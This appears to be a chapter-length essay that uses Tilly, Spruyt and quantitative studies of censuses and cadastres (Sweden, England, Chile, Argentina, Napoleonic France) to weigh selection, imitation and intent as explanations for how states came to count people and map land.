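The best-known selection argument about states comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). Tilly argues that European rulers fought wars to hold off rivals and enjoy power in a secure or growing territory. Wars cost money, so rulers borrowed from merchants and taxed whoever they could reach. To tax people reliably, they had to disarm or buy off the local lords who stood in the way. They ended up with treasuries, courts, police forces and account keepers. According to Tilly, rulers did not set out to create national states and usually did not foresee them.

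Tilly says that before the twentieth century, competition was likely to eliminate states that put little effort into war. The survivors' institutions also tended to last. Taxes and spending jumped in wartime and did not fall back to their old level in peacetime, a pattern often called a ratchet. French royal debt grew from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion in 1715, or about eighteen years' revenue. In general, Tilly says, the more costly the activity, the greater the "organizational residue" it leaves. Brandenburg-Prussia, for example, built an immense bureaucracy as it tried to match the armies of larger neighbours from a small population.

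The argument has all the parts that a selection explanation needs, but it is a sketch. Tilly warns that the essay contains "no evidence worthy of the name", and whether war drove rulers to count people and map land is a separate historical question. In his account, the pressure that built tax offices also helped to build parliaments, because rulers needed things that their subjects could withhold. Where ordinary people resisted strongly, rulers conceded rights, representative bodies and courts of appeal, which limited what rulers could do later.

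In the early fourteenth century, territorial states, city-states and leagues of trading towns were all doing well. By the middle of the seventeenth, the city-states and leagues had fallen behind. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, asks why territorial states, whose rulers claimed final authority within fixed borders, displaced the other two. War alone doesn't explain it. In the mid-fifteenth century, the city-state of Venice and its mainland territories had 60% more revenue than France, and that revenue could be used to hire mercenaries.

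Spruyt argues that territorial rulers were better at stopping their own members from cheating and at keeping promises to outsiders. The Hanseatic League, a group of northern European trading towns, shows the difference. When England accused its members of piracy, the league replied that it had no control over individual towns. It sometimes deliberately kept its membership vague so that foreign governments could not be sure whom an agreement bound. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the German princes refused to recognise the league but admitted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as separate cities. The three were much weaker than the league had been in its prime, but other governments could tell where their authority began and ended.

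Rival forms disappeared in several ways. Territorial states absorbed some towns, other towns left the Hansa for the protection of a prince, and princes copied the administration of successful states. In the Price equation, conquest and defection belong to the first term because they shift people and resources between units, while copying belongs to the second. All of these involved deliberate choices, but a town council that left the Hansa was probably thinking about its own trade rather than the future of the sovereign state.

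Spruyt counts common weights, measures and coinage among the advantages of territorial states, which connects his case to legibility. Italian city-states mostly standardised their measures only in the eighteenth century. But in France, one of the winners, the *pinte* still varied from town to town on the eve of the Revolution, so common measures are unlikely to have decided the contest. Spruyt also accepts that shifting trade routes, better ships and migrating herring may have contributed to the losers' decline.

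The political scientist Allan Dafoe applies similar reasoning to technology. He argues that military and economic competition limits which combinations of technology and social organisation can last, a view he calls "military–economic adaptationism". Dafoe also suggests that scholars who emphasise human choice and those who emphasise technology's own momentum may both be right, but at different scales. A historian who reads a benefits agency's minutes will find officials arguing over suppliers, privacy and cost, any of whom might have prevailed. Someone comparing fifty countries over a century may find that most ended up with similar systems.

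Harsher competition leaves institutions fewer options. A rich country with secure borders can run an inefficient tax office for decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a sweeping warning that those who resist pressure to replace people with AI will eventually lose their place to those who don't. That may be true of firms with thin profit margins, but applying it to a tax authority with no competitors would require explaining who would displace it and how.

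### When a useful effect explains nothing

Selection stories are easy to make up. Suppose that linked records make benefit claimants more obedient, and that obedient claimants suit the government. That would not be enough to show why the government linked the records. Philosophers call it a functional explanation when someone uses a practice's effects to explain why the practice exists.

The social theorist Jon Elster attacked Marx and his followers for explaining social arrangements by what they achieve. Elster accepts such explanations in biology, where natural selection connects a trait's useful effect to its spread, but thinks that social science usually has no comparable mechanism. As a review of his book on Marx in The New York Review of Books summarises his position, it makes no sense to say that an arrangement takes hold because of what it achieves until someone shows how the choices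 of individuals bring that about.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's explanations, thought we can have good evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism. He was right in principle. If governments linked their records whenever doing so would make claimants obedient, and not otherwise, we would suspect a connection even without knowing how it worked. But establishing that pattern would take many comparable cases, not a few striking examples.

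A more promising approach is to supply the mechanism Elster asks for, as the budget example does. Finance ministry officials look at the figures agencies send them and give more money to the agencies with the best ones. This explains the outcome by individual choices, as an intentional explanation would. The only difference is that an intentional explanation requires someone to have wanted the outcome and acted to bring it about, and none of the officials was trying to change the balance between citizens and the state. To show that this happened in a real government, a researcher would have to identify who allocated the money, what they saw when they did it, and what else they could have funded.

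Spruyt also warns that theorists often look at an institution that exists, work out what it is good for, and conclude that it had to arise. He therefore examines the alternatives people had at the time. The towns that left the Hansa could have stayed, and some did for a long while. Similarly, a benefits agency that linked its files could have hired more interviewers, and its papers may show why it didn't.

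Under the budget mechanism, the data-heavy branch grew because it could report savings. If claimants also became more obedient, that was a side effect and did not contribute to the growth. Similarly, animals have haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and it also happens to make blood red. Emergent disempowerment is a claim about such side effects, so its defenders don't need to show that disempowering people was useful to anyone. They do need to show that the same trait that benefits the agency also reduces citizens' influence, because a branch could report savings from correcting its own arithmetic without reducing Antoine's influence.

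### If states no longer die

Another objection is that Tilly's argument relied on conquest, while modern states rarely disappear, however badly they are run. Tilly notes that the pressure had eased by the late twentieth century, when clients of the United States and the Soviet Union could get weapons from their patron and neglect their own capacity for war. Recognition by other governments also protects weak states. Bremen and Hamburg were never great powers, but they remained independent actors for centuries after Westphalia.

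Selection among states was also slow when it did operate. The contest Spruyt describes took more than three centuries, and the last Italian city-states survived until Napoleon. Selection this slow cannot explain a change within a decade in how governments read files.

One reply is that the average can change without any unit dying. In the invented government, every agency survived, but the average moved because some grew faster than others. Countries with growing economies can likewise come to account for more of the world's people, money or trade. But this too is slow, and it is hard to attribute a country's growth to its databases when so much else affects it.

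Copying is much faster. Spruyt describes Italian elites who recognised the weakness of their divided city-states and, without having to be conquered first, took Frederick the Great's Prussia and Catherine the Great's Russia as models. Governments can now buy the same software as a neighbour within months. Competition still matters in this reply, since fear of falling behind may make leaders look abroad, but most of the change moves from the first term of the equation to the second. Leaders choose what to copy, and they can choose badly. Spruyt specifies that people copied what they *perceived* to be superior. A minister visiting a foreign benefits agency will see the dashboard and hear about the savings, but is less likely to meet the people whose payments were stopped by mistake.

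The remaining reply is that selection now works mainly inside states. Programmes end, agencies merge, and every budget creates winners and losers, so there are far more rounds of competition than among countries. Agencies might also move in a particular direction if they fix errors that cost them money sooner than errors that cost citizens money. The case for a selection pressure looks strongest within states, although politics constantly interferes with it. Legislators protect agencies that employ their voters, and a scandal can halt a programme whose figures looked excellent.

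Medieval princes could not opt out of war without risking their territory, but a legislature has more control over pressures inside the state. If it discovers that it has been funding whatever is easiest to count, it can decide to count something else, such as successful appeals by claimants, or stop allocating money that way. If it sees the problem and changes nothing, the outcome starts to look like a choice.

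### Telling the explanations apart

Besides selection and intent, institutions can change in a particular direction through imitation or through drift, meaning chance differences that happen to add up. Several observations could help tell these causes apart.

| | Timing | Who gains | Spread across regimes | After leaders change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The trait comes first and growth follows | Units with the trait, whether or not they expected to | Similar wherever units face similar competition | Continues as long as the same things bring success |
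| Imitation | Adoption follows contact with an admired example | Often the model or its suppliers, and the copiers only sometimes | Follows contacts, such as alliances or shared suppliers | Continues if new leaders admire the same model |
| Drift | No regular order | No consistent group | Different directions in different places | No consistent effect |
| Intent | Plans or lobbying come first, often when someone's power is at risk | The people who pushed for the change | Depends on what rulers want and what can stop them | Stops or reverses if successors want something else |

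Researchers can easily mistake which came first, because an agency with a growing budget can afford more software, so budget growth may lead to data use rather than the other way round. A researcher would need to know how much each agency relied on data before its budget grew. A case where the funding formula changed for an unrelated reason would help even more. If data-heavy agencies stopped growing faster than others after the ministry stopped rewarding countable savings, that would be good evidence for selection.

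Drift is the only explanation that arithmetic can sometimes rule out. Suppose the invented government has only ten agencies, whose budget growth varies at random with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Chance alone would typically move the average reliance on data up or down by about 0.005 in one cycle, and by only about 0.02 over twenty cycles, because random steps partly cancel out. Chance could easily explain a rise of 0.01 over three cycles, but a rise from 0.50 to 0.72 is far too large.

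Who gained from a change is, by itself, weak evidence of intent, since people can exploit records that others built for ordinary purposes. It is stronger evidence if those who gained had pressed for the change beforehand, especially if they gave something up to get it. For example, competition for budgets would not easily explain why an agency spends heavily on linking opposition activists' files when it has no savings to report.

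If democracies and dictatorships adopt linked records at about the same rate, a desire to control the population is probably not necessary for adoption. That desire could still determine how each government uses the records. Researchers should therefore compare which files governments link first and whom they investigate, as well as who buys the software. A company selling to both kinds of government could also produce similar adoption rates, even without much competition between agencies.

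A change of leaders comes closest to a natural experiment. Surveyors worked on the French cadastre for three decades after Napoleon's fall, so his intentions can't explain why they finished it. But local landowners got to decide what each plot was worth because the royalists won. Studies of leadership changes should therefore track whether the records survive separately from who controls their use.

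## Why did states begin to count people and map land?

If Tilly was right that war led European states to build tax offices, war might also explain why governments began to count people and map land. But rulers might have had reasons that had little to do with war, such as settling a frontier or taking land back from the nobility. Or the demand might have come from outside the government, from landowners who wanted clear boundaries or citizens who wanted their region to get its share of seats in parliament.

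These explanations overlap, since a king who fears his neighbour may also have plans for his nobles, but they imply different patterns in when and where records appear. If war was the main cause, new records should appear around military crises, and earliest in the states with the most dangerous neighbours. If rulers' plans mattered most, record-making should follow those plans and stall when the ruler dies or loses interest. If the demand came from society, records should appear where the groups that wanted them had influence and be missing where powerful groups objected, even in strong states.

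*Cadasters and Economic Growth* (D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson, 2023) traces land registers in 159 present-day countries from the year 1000 to 2015. Early modern European governments often created registers to raise money for war. Colonial governments created them while redistributing land, and nineteenth-century European governments did so while reforming agriculture. More recently, foreign donors have driven reforms in developing countries. D'Arcy and colleagues call the causes of reform "something of a black box". Some registers did not last. The Ottoman Empire gave up its register around 1600 and Russia did the same around 1650, while conflict destroyed those of Cambodia and Laos in the 1970s.

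### Measuring when states began to count

The broadest evidence on counting people is the Information Capacity Dataset, which Thomas Brambor, Agustín Goenaga, Johannes Lindvall and Jan Teorell built at Lund University in Sweden. According to Our World in Data's *Population census recently completed* (2023), the dataset covers 85 political units from 1750 to 2015. It records which of five institutions each had: a regular and reliable census, regular statistical yearbooks, a civil register, a population register, and a government statistics agency.

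*The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2016) presented an early version of an index of states' ability to collect information, based only on the census, the statistical agency and the official yearbook. It counted a census as modern only if the law obliged people to answer and officials recorded everyone in a defined territory individually, at about the same time. They also had to repeat the census regularly and publish the results. By this standard, Sweden held the first modern census of a populous country in 1749, although parish clergy compiled it from their registers instead of going door to door. The United States followed in 1790. Permanent statistical agencies became common only from the 1830s, and Austria published the first official yearbook in 1828.

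Adding up the institutions a country has would treat them all as equally informative. Brambor and colleagues instead use item response theory, a method that examiners use to score tests whose questions differ in difficulty. Each country has an unobserved level of information capacity, θ, in a given year. Each institution has a difficulty, β, and a discrimination, λ, which measures how sharply it separates countries with high and low capacity. The probability that a country has the institution is

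P = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(θ − β)))

The average θ is zero. The table gives the estimates for 1750–1970 and the probabilities they imply for two imaginary countries.

| | Difficulty, β | Discrimination, λ | Probability if θ = 0.5 | Probability if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.47 | 2.57 | 52% | 80% |
| Statistical agency | 0.28 | 5.43 | 77% | 98% |
| Yearbook | 0.87 | 3.83 | 20% | 62% |

A yearbook is therefore the best evidence of high capacity, and the lack of an agency is a strong sign of low capacity.

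The index measures whether institutions existed, which is not quite the same as what a government knew. Sweden kept its first population tables secret for fear that enemies would learn how few people it had, and published no official report until 1761. During the Second World War, many countries' scores fell because they postponed censuses and stopped publishing yearbooks. Yet governments that were rationing food and conscripting soldiers may well have known more about individuals than before. This is a particular problem when using the index to study war. The index also leaves out the cadastre, so it can't show why states mapped land.

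### Voters and political competition

The final version of the research, published in 2019, examines how changes in political regimes affected information capacity. It finds that extensions of the right to vote are associated with higher information capacity, but increases in political competition are not. A country can easily have one without the other, because parties can compete fiercely for the votes of a few thousand property owners, and a dictator can let every adult vote in an election with one candidate.

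The link with suffrage has several possible explanations. A government that lets more people vote has to list them and divide seats among districts. New voters may also ask for schools and pensions, which are hard to run without knowing how many children and old people there are. But good registers also make it easier to extend the vote, so they could have led to wider suffrage instead, or industrialization could have encouraged both. A wider electorate might also push a government to publish more of what it already knows, which would raise its score without making citizens more legible.

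States did not need to be democracies to develop high information capacity. In Brambor and colleagues' 2016 figures, non-democracies were among the highest-scoring countries in the nineteenth century. Most democracies had fairly high information capacity by 1950, but they were also mostly rich, and richer countries tended to score higher in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

Motives varied between countries. The American census of 1790 was meant to settle how many representatives each state would send to Congress. Many supporters of the British census in the early nineteenth century distrusted the government and hoped that published statistics would guard against corruption. Both cases fit the social-demand explanation, though the Americans who wanted the count were also designing the government. In Russia, by contrast, the tsar's government put its first statistical office inside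 the new Ministry of Police in 1811. That looks much more like a ruler's design, although the office was founded during the Napoleonic Wars.

### England's missing cadastre

The sociologists Emigh, Riley and Ahmed (2009), in *From Rights to Land*, argue that most accounts of official counting and mapping focus too much on the state. They compare land surveys in England, the United States and Italy, and say that modern surveying in all three places grew out of markets in farmland before central governments took it up. Medieval surveys had recorded who held which rights, usually based on the sworn testimony of local men. By the eighteenth century, professional surveyors with specialized instruments were measuring the land itself, because buyers and owners needed to know exactly what they had.

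England had one of the most centralized states in medieval Europe, and in 1086 it carried out a survey on a scale that no other European state of the time could match. William the Conqueror's officials had local courts report who owned each estate before and after his conquest, and how many ploughs, mills and fishponds it had. The results became known as Domesday Book. Its purpose is uncertain. Two years before the survey, William had struggled to collect a tax for defence against the Danes, which suggests a military motive, but he may also have wanted to settle who owned what after the conquest. Few people seem to have consulted the book at first, as only ten references to anyone using its information survive from before 1135.

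A strong state and frequent wars were not enough to give England an early national cadastre. Emigh and colleagues explain its absence by the position of the landowners. The English monarchy had become strong by working with the lords, who provided its soldiers and much of its money and ran its administration. In return, the lords had great freedom on their manors. A lord could beat or sell his unfree peasants, who could bring complaints only to his court. Parliament also gave landowners a single place to bargain with the king over taxes. Most early English land surveys were connected with taxes for war, so the crown had the motive that Tilly describes. But when the government began gathering much more information in the late seventeenth century, it concentrated on commerce and mostly left landed wealth alone.

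England had plenty of surveyors. Kain's *Maps and Rural Land Management in Early Modern Europe* describes how English landowners began to pay for maps in the sixteenth century. In 1596 the surveyor Ralph Agas recommended maps as a way to locate land precisely, manage it and keep a permanent record. A London hospital had Christopher Saxton survey its estates in Kent and Essex. Maps were also useful in court, and Saxton mapped watercourses in Yorkshire for mill owners who were arguing over dams and the right to take water. So landlords and judges were gaining maps of parts of the English countryside while the government had no general map of who owned it.

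The other two cases turned out differently:

| | Position of landowners | Main purpose of the survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Lords kept royal officials off their manors | Tax | No central cadastre |
| United States | Land speculators needed the government to register and enforce their claims | Colonization | A national land survey from the late eighteenth century |
| Lombardy, under Austrian rule | Landlords lived in towns and were used to working through public institutions | Tax | A survey in 1719–1733, despite landowners' resistance |

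Emigh and colleagues conclude that whether a central survey succeeded depended on what landowners wanted and what the survey was for. Comparing England with Lombardy is more informative than comparing it with the United States, because the English and Lombard surveys were both for tax. England and the United States differed in both what landowners wanted and what the survey was for, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more. But Lombardy also had foreign rulers, unlike England, and they may have cared less about offending local landowners.

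The English state could evidently organize a large land survey when landowners were in no position to refuse, as in Ireland. In 1585, surveyors began mapping confiscated land in Munster, in the south, so that the English authorities could divide it among settlers. After the Irish rebellion of 1641, the authorities confiscated almost half the country, and William Petty's Down Survey of 1655–1657 mapped it parish by parish. These surveys support Emigh and colleagues' emphasis on landowners, but they also show that a state-centred account works well for conquered territory, where the government could act on its own plans.

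The three cases therefore favour different explanations. In the United States, settlers and speculators wanted what the government was offering. Lombardy's survey was a ruler's project that landowners failed to stop, even though its techniques came from the land market. England shows that social groups can also explain why a state did not keep records, which is easy to miss in a history of only successful surveys.

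### Sweden's maps of 1628

The war explanation should fit Sweden well. *Scandinavian Renaissance Cartography* describes how Denmark and Sweden both used maps to support territorial claims after the union of the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish crowns broke up in the sixteenth century. *The struggle on 'Fredsmilen'*, a study of maps in Swedish administration, reports that historians broadly agree that the seventeenth-century Swedish state built its bureaucracy to get soldiers and taxes from peasants.

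Sweden already had written registers of farms. From the 1530s, King Gustav Vasa's officials updated their land books every year, and tax collectors used them for their accounts. In 1628, his grandson Gustav II Adolf, then at war with Poland, ordered the mathematician Andreas Bureus to map the whole kingdom. In the opening of his instruction, which Rystedt (2006) translates in *The cadastral cartographic heritage of Sweden*, the king said he wanted to improve his country as well as defend it from the enemy, and hoped that maps would show him where it needed "repairs and improvements".

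Bureus had to map every town, the fields, meadows and forests of every village, and all harbours and navigable rivers. He started by training six young men. The crown soon gave him other duties and moved the survey to the board that managed crown lands. In 1636 the board issued rules for the maps, which required surveyors to colour ploughed land grey, meadows green and bogs yellow. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Edition of old large scale maps*, a project to publish the early maps, dates them to 1630–1655 and counts more than 12,000. Tollin's *When Sweden was Put on the Map* puts the number at about 15,000 and says nothing else in the world at the time matched their scale and uniformity.

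The purpose of the maps is hard to establish. They may not have been made for tax, since tax collectors already had the written land books. *The National Board of Surveying and Mapping's archives*, a guide from the Swedish mapping agency Lantmäteriet, says it is unclear whether the maps of 1630–1650 were meant as a basis for taxation. The Sveaborg Project, a history website at the University of Helsinki, suggests that the early books of maps were compiled to clarify taxation and ownership, and so help fund the military, but it contrasts them with later maps, which it says were made for taxation. So the early maps may have helped officials understand the tax base without changing what anyone paid.

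The overview the king had asked for took much longer. Surveyors did not complete a detailed map of Sweden until 1688, more than fifty years after his death. The government treated the map as a military secret, but someone took it from the archive and copied it, and it came back with holes where the copyist had pinned it down.

By then the detailed maps had other uses. In the later seventeenth century, the crown took back land it had given to nobles, a policy known as the reduction. Tollin notes that most maps from 1680–1700 show farms affected by it. New instructions in 1688 also allowed surveyors to help landowners settle boundary disputes and divide land. In the eighteenth century, surveyors came to work mainly on consolidating farms, because many farmers owned narrow strips scattered around their village.

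In Burlöv, a village in the far south of Sweden, a surveyor divided the fields among six farms in 1777–1778, but each farm still had several pieces of land. Another reallotment in 1817 gave each farm a single holding. One owner had to move his buildings to his new land, and his neighbours had to help him. The new farms were easier to work, but the villagers had less freedom to leave things as they were. Surveyors remapped almost all of Sweden's villages in the century after an 1827 law, and officials still consult those maps when someone wants to subdivide land.

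War and a ruler's ambition both help to explain why the Swedish survey began, and the king mentioned both in the same sentence of his instruction. They explain less about why it lasted, since landowners' disputes and the government's farm policy gave surveyors work long after the original military situation had changed. Consolidating farms was arguably one of the improvements the king had in mind, but nobody in 1628 was planning the rearrangement of Burlöv.

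This pattern is compatible with *The Cadastral Map in the Service of the State* (Kain and Baigent, 1992), the standard history of property mapping in Europe and its colonies. The book treats private estate maps as precursors of state cadastres and traces the use of government maps in taxation, forestry, land reclamation, colonization and the enclosure of common fields. Kain and Baigent write that a cadastral map "both reflects and consolidates the power of those who commission it". This describes the maps of confiscated land in Ireland well. In Sweden, people whom the king had never consulted also learned to use the maps, so knowing who commissioned them does not tell us who benefited.

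### Did war or imitation predict adoption?

War could interrupt official statistics as well as prompt them. Prussia opened a statistical office in 1805, at its king's urging, closed it after Napoleon defeated its army at Jena in 1806, and reopened it in 1810 to help rebuild the state. France founded an office in 1800, closed it in 1812, the year Napoleon invaded Russia, and did not reopen it until 1833. The Prussian case can support or weaken the war explanation, depending on the period a researcher chooses. On balance, it supports the view that rivalry between states encouraged counting, but the French case does not.

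There is also good evidence that states imitated one another. The French model of a statistical office influenced both the territories Napoleon controlled and the countries that fought him. From 1853, statisticians met at international congresses to agree on standards, which made it easier for later adopters to import methods from abroad. Brambor and colleagues say that leaders of newly independent Latin American countries wanted censuses partly to establish their rule at home and partly to look like the heads of modern nations. In such cases, a government may adopt a census because foreign governments respect the practice, even if it has no immediate use for the figures.

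Countries that began late also tended to introduce the census, agency and yearbook closer together than the pioneers had. Brambor and colleagues attribute the shorter gaps to this international collaboration. They may be right, but part of the difference was unavoidable, because Sweden held its census 79 years before any country published an official yearbook, while a country that started in 1860 could copy all three at once.

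Few studies directly test whether war or a neighbour's example predicts adoption. Researchers have mostly used the large datasets to answer other questions. D'Arcy and colleagues, for example, study economic growth. *Cadastral Reform and Social Conflict* (Valsecchi, Olsson and Kopylova, 2026) comes closer, covering 22 major land-register reforms between 1814 and 2014. In the raw figures, civil war was most intense about twenty years before a reform and then declined. This might mean that governments introduced cadastres once it was peaceful enough to send out surveyors, or that an earlier war had convinced them they needed better control of the land. Valsecchi and colleagues estimate each country's chance of reform from its earlier conflicts, but only to make a fairer comparison of what happened afterwards. They do not test the effect of wars between states or of reforms in neighbouring countries.

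A direct test would follow countries that did not yet have a census or cadastre and record which ones adopted one each year. It would need data on each country's recent wars and military threats, national income, suffrage and landowners' power, and on what its neighbours had done. The effects of imitation and war would still be difficult to separate, because neighbours often fight in the same wars. Researchers could compare countries' trade and diplomatic contacts with their distance from the fighting, since a government can copy a distant ally that faces different enemies. They would also have to include countries that never adopted a census or a cadastre. England repeatedly fought France and could observe the Napoleonic cadastre, yet Kain and Baigent wrote in 1992 that England and Wales still had no complete equivalent.

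## Did better records make states more powerful?

Britain helped to defeat Napoleon without a national cadastre, so a state could be powerful without one. But one example can't establish whether records usually made states more powerful. If they did not, competition between states would not have favoured record-keeping, and something else must have spread it. Most researchers have tested whether records helped by studying taxes, since a tax office has an obvious use for a list of people or a map of fields.

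### Guessed ages

A test needs a measure of how much a government knows. One is how strongly reported ages bunch at numbers ending in 0 and 5, the tendency mentioned earlier. *The Art of Counting the Governed*, by the political scientists Lee and Zhang (2013), measures this bunching with an index that the demographer Myers devised in 1940.

The index groups people by the last digit of their age. If everyone reports correctly, each digit should have about 10% of the population. Deaths distort this slightly, because there are more people aged 20 than 29, and more aged 30 than 39. Myers therefore counted the population ten times, moving the age range up by a year each time, so that each digit was the starting digit once. The index is half the sum of the differences between each digit's share and 10%, ignoring plus and minus signs.

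Suppose an invented census of 1,000 people gives these figures after the correction for deaths:

| Last digit of age | People | Share | Distance from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% | +10 |
| 5 | 160 | 16% | +6 |
| Each of the other eight digits | 80 | 8% | −2 |

The distances add up to 10 + 6 + (8 × 2) = 32, and the score is half of that, 16. At least 16% of these people must have given a wrong age, because that many would have to move to another digit to even out the shares. A perfect census scores 0, and one in which every age ended in the same digit would score 90. Switzerland's 2000 census scored 0.15, France's 2006 census 0.3, and Sierra Leone's 2004 census 22.

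The score can make age data look more accurate than they are. Lee and Zhang give an example in which about 70% of people in their twenties report odd ages and about 70% of people in their thirties report even ones. Most of the errors cancel out, so no final digit ends up more than two percentage points from its expected share.

Ages are useful here because people mostly need to know their age when they deal with officials, for instance to enrol in school, vote or join the army. Birth certificates also help people keep track of their age. Lee and Zhang quote a Moroccan woman who, when a census-taker pressed her for an estimate, replied, "I have nothing to estimate with." Across 49 countries, the index correlated at −0.72 with the share of births that parents registered. The correlation was still −0.67 after Lee and Zhang removed the effect of national income, so the index seems to capture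 more than wealth.

People can have contact with the state without obeying it. Lee and Zhang give the example of Italy, where people evade many rules but have to think about the state constantly to do so. They also find that the reach of the state affects the risk of civil war independently of economic conditions, which suggests that this reach matters for more than revenue.

The measure makes it hard to tell whether information *causes* power, because people learn their ages partly through schools, clinics and conscription offices that have already reached them. A strong state could therefore have both accurate age records and high tax revenue, even if its tax office never used the census.

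### Better-informed states collect more tax

Vom Hau and colleagues compared this index with tax revenue between 1980 and 2010, using one observation per country per decade. Their regression accounts for income per head, democracy, population density and rough terrain. Among countries similar in these respects, one with accuracy one standard deviation higher collected about an extra 3.1% of national income in tax. Without the adjustments, the gap was 6.5% of national income, so about half of it came from other differences between countries, such as better-informed countries being richer.

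The details fit the theory less well. Accurate ages were associated with an extra 1.0% of national income in direct taxes, such as those on income, profits and land, and an extra 2.1% in indirect taxes, such as those on sales and imports. There was no clear link with personal income tax, although no common tax depends more on information about individuals. Vom Hau and colleagues suggest that this is because many developing countries collect little income tax and rates have become lower and flatter since the 1980s. That is plausible, but it leaves the evidence weakest for the tax for which the theory predicts the strongest link.

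The regression also compares different countries in the same decade rather than following each country as its records improve. If Sweden has more accurate age data and higher taxes than Pakistan, centuries of Swedish administration could explain both.

Lee and Zhang's later article, from 2017, compares provinces within 12 countries, according to Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on the article. Provinces with more accurate age data collected more income tax, but the relationship was weak. A rise of one standard deviation in accuracy went with a rise of only about 0.06 standard deviations in income tax as a share of the province's output. According to the notes, Lee and Zhang consider the result suggestive rather than causal.

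### Chile, Argentina and the second use of a record

Present-day comparisons can't show whether better records or more powerful states came first, so vom Hau and colleagues also studied Chile and Argentina in the nineteenth century, when both were building their tax systems. They argue that information came first and reduced the cost of everything that followed. Economists call this an economy of scope, meaning that producing one thing makes it cheaper to produce another. A land register compiled for one tax can help officials design the next. Clerks trained on a census can later collect figures on trade or disease.

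Chile started with poor records. In the 1830s its census reached only about half of the country's administrative units, and the census director advised adding 10% to the totals. Local commissions drew up a land register of only about 12,000 rural properties. In 1834 the finance minister blamed poor revenue partly on "arbitrary and inefficient tax collection" and the lack of proper procedures for gathering data.

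Chile's statistics office opened in the 1840s with a handful of staff and relied heavily on parish priests' records of births and deaths. By 1854 it could get census returns from every unit within six months. From 1869 its inspectors toured the country and trained local staff to collect many kinds of data, an example of the economy of scope. Chile's taxes other than customs duties grew almost fortyfold between 1840 and 1875. The land register of 1874 was the first to include urban property, and Chile introduced a tax on urban property in 1878. By 1883 this tax and new taxes on income and inheritance were together the third-largest source of revenue.

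That sequence is good evidence that records can make new taxes possible. It is less clear how much of Chile's overall growth in revenue they explain, since the country also had several commodity booms and won two wars against its northern neighbours in the same period. The government still knew who owned what and could have kept taxing property, but it soon abolished the new taxes because a boom in nitrate exports gave it an easier source of revenue.

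In Argentina, tax revenue rose from 2% of national income in 1864 to 5% in the early 1870s. The national statistics office opened in 1864 with a director, three officials and a concierge. Such a small office is unlikely to have caused much of this increase, especially as the country had only recently reunited and most of its revenue came from customs duties. Argentina's 1869 census also recorded ages slightly less accurately than Sierra Leone's did in 2004. Argentina's score was 23.7 in 1869 and fell to 17.8 by 1895.

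The evidence from the 1890s is more specific, because it shows officials using particular figures to decide on particular taxes. Argentine officials used monthly figures on the production, consumption and stocks of alcohol to see what happened when they raised the tax on it. They also used prices in foreign ports to set the official values on which importers paid duty.

Vom Hau and colleagues argue that revenue did not play a fundamental role in building information capacity, because the early statistics offices were so cheap. But they were cheap partly because priests and provincial governors collected much of the data, through networks that had already been paid for.

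### The Napoleonic cadastre

France offers a more demanding test. It had a centralized government with tax collectors in every department. Surveyors mapped the country piece by piece over four decades, so researchers can compare places with and without a cadastre under the same laws. Degrave worked out when surveyors reached 2,697 cantons, or 93% of those that existed in 1807, between that year and 1845. A canton was a group of typically about a dozen communes.

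Degrave's method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose surveyors map half of one department in a decade and none of another. If land-tax revenue falls by 5% in the first and 3% in the second, Degrave would attribute the extra two-point fall to the survey. This assumes that revenue would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both departments. Degrave cannot test the assumption directly, but departments that surveyors later mapped to different extents had followed similar trends beforehand.

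The results were disappointing for anyone who expects maps to produce power:

- Land-tax revenue did not rise as surveyors covered more of a department. If anything, it fell.
- The officials in charge of tax collection did not become more professional. Degrave's signs of professionalism were that collectors came from outside the department and moved between posts, and neither became more common.
- Governments spent no less on lodging soldiers with people who were late to pay.
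- Villagers attacked the gendarmes, the rural police, slightly less often after the early surveys, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The law fixed each department's total, so a more accurate map couldn't raise revenue unless politicians decided to ask for more. The cadastre's failure to make the tax fairer is more informative. After Napoleon's fall, communes whose tax had gone up because of the survey complained and got the increases cancelled. The law of 1821 then ended attempts to correct differences between communes, and the new valuations were used only to divide each commune's bill among its own taxpayers.

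French governments meanwhile turned to other sources of money. Indirect taxes rose from 20% of ordinary revenue at the start of the century to about 60% from the 1820s. Governments had political reasons to leave the land tax alone. Landowners wanted it low, and until 1848 only men who paid a lot of it could vote, so keeping it down also kept the electorate small. By the time surveyors had finished measuring the land, the land tax was a much less important source of revenue.

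The maps did have other effects. Five years after a centrally run survey, a canton was 3.6% more likely to have a public building project approved, though only for smaller projects. Surveys also seem to have encouraged communes to rent out or sell their common land, since a map showed its boundaries and a valuation showed what it could earn. Degrave has records of common land for only 28 departments and treats this result with caution. Both effects count as infrastructural power in Mann's sense, because they made it easier to get things done locally, even though the treasury gained nothing.

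The most favourable result comes from 1881. Degrave compared communes where state-appointed experts had valued the land before 1821 with neighbouring communes across a boundary, where local landowners had valued it later. The communes with outside experts collected about 3.5% more direct tax per head. Degrave suggests people were more willing to pay when a neutral outsider had set the value.

The comparison is imperfect because surveyors had tended to start with more populous places closer to administrative towns. Degrave adjusts for these differences but cannot rule out others. The comparison is between two kinds of cadastre, so it can't show whether either was better than none. The 3.5% gain is also small, at less than 0.06% a year over the sixty years from 1821 to 1881. By contrast, data-heavy agencies in the invented government used earlier to illustrate the Price equation grew 10% faster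 than the others in every budget cycle.

In the journal version, *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), Degrave concludes that the cadastre failed to bring about broad tax reform but arguably strengthened the state's local reach.

### A thousand years of land registers

The worldwide dataset of D'Arcy and colleagues is more encouraging, at least for economic growth. They score each country's land register every year by multiplying three numbers: 1 if a state register exists and 0 if not, 1 if it has maps and 0.75 if it is only written, and the share of the territory it covers. A written register covering 40% of a country scores 1 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, and a register with maps of the whole country scores 1. Between 1000 and 2015, China accumulated the equivalent of 980 years with a complete, mapped register, while the median country accumulated 48.

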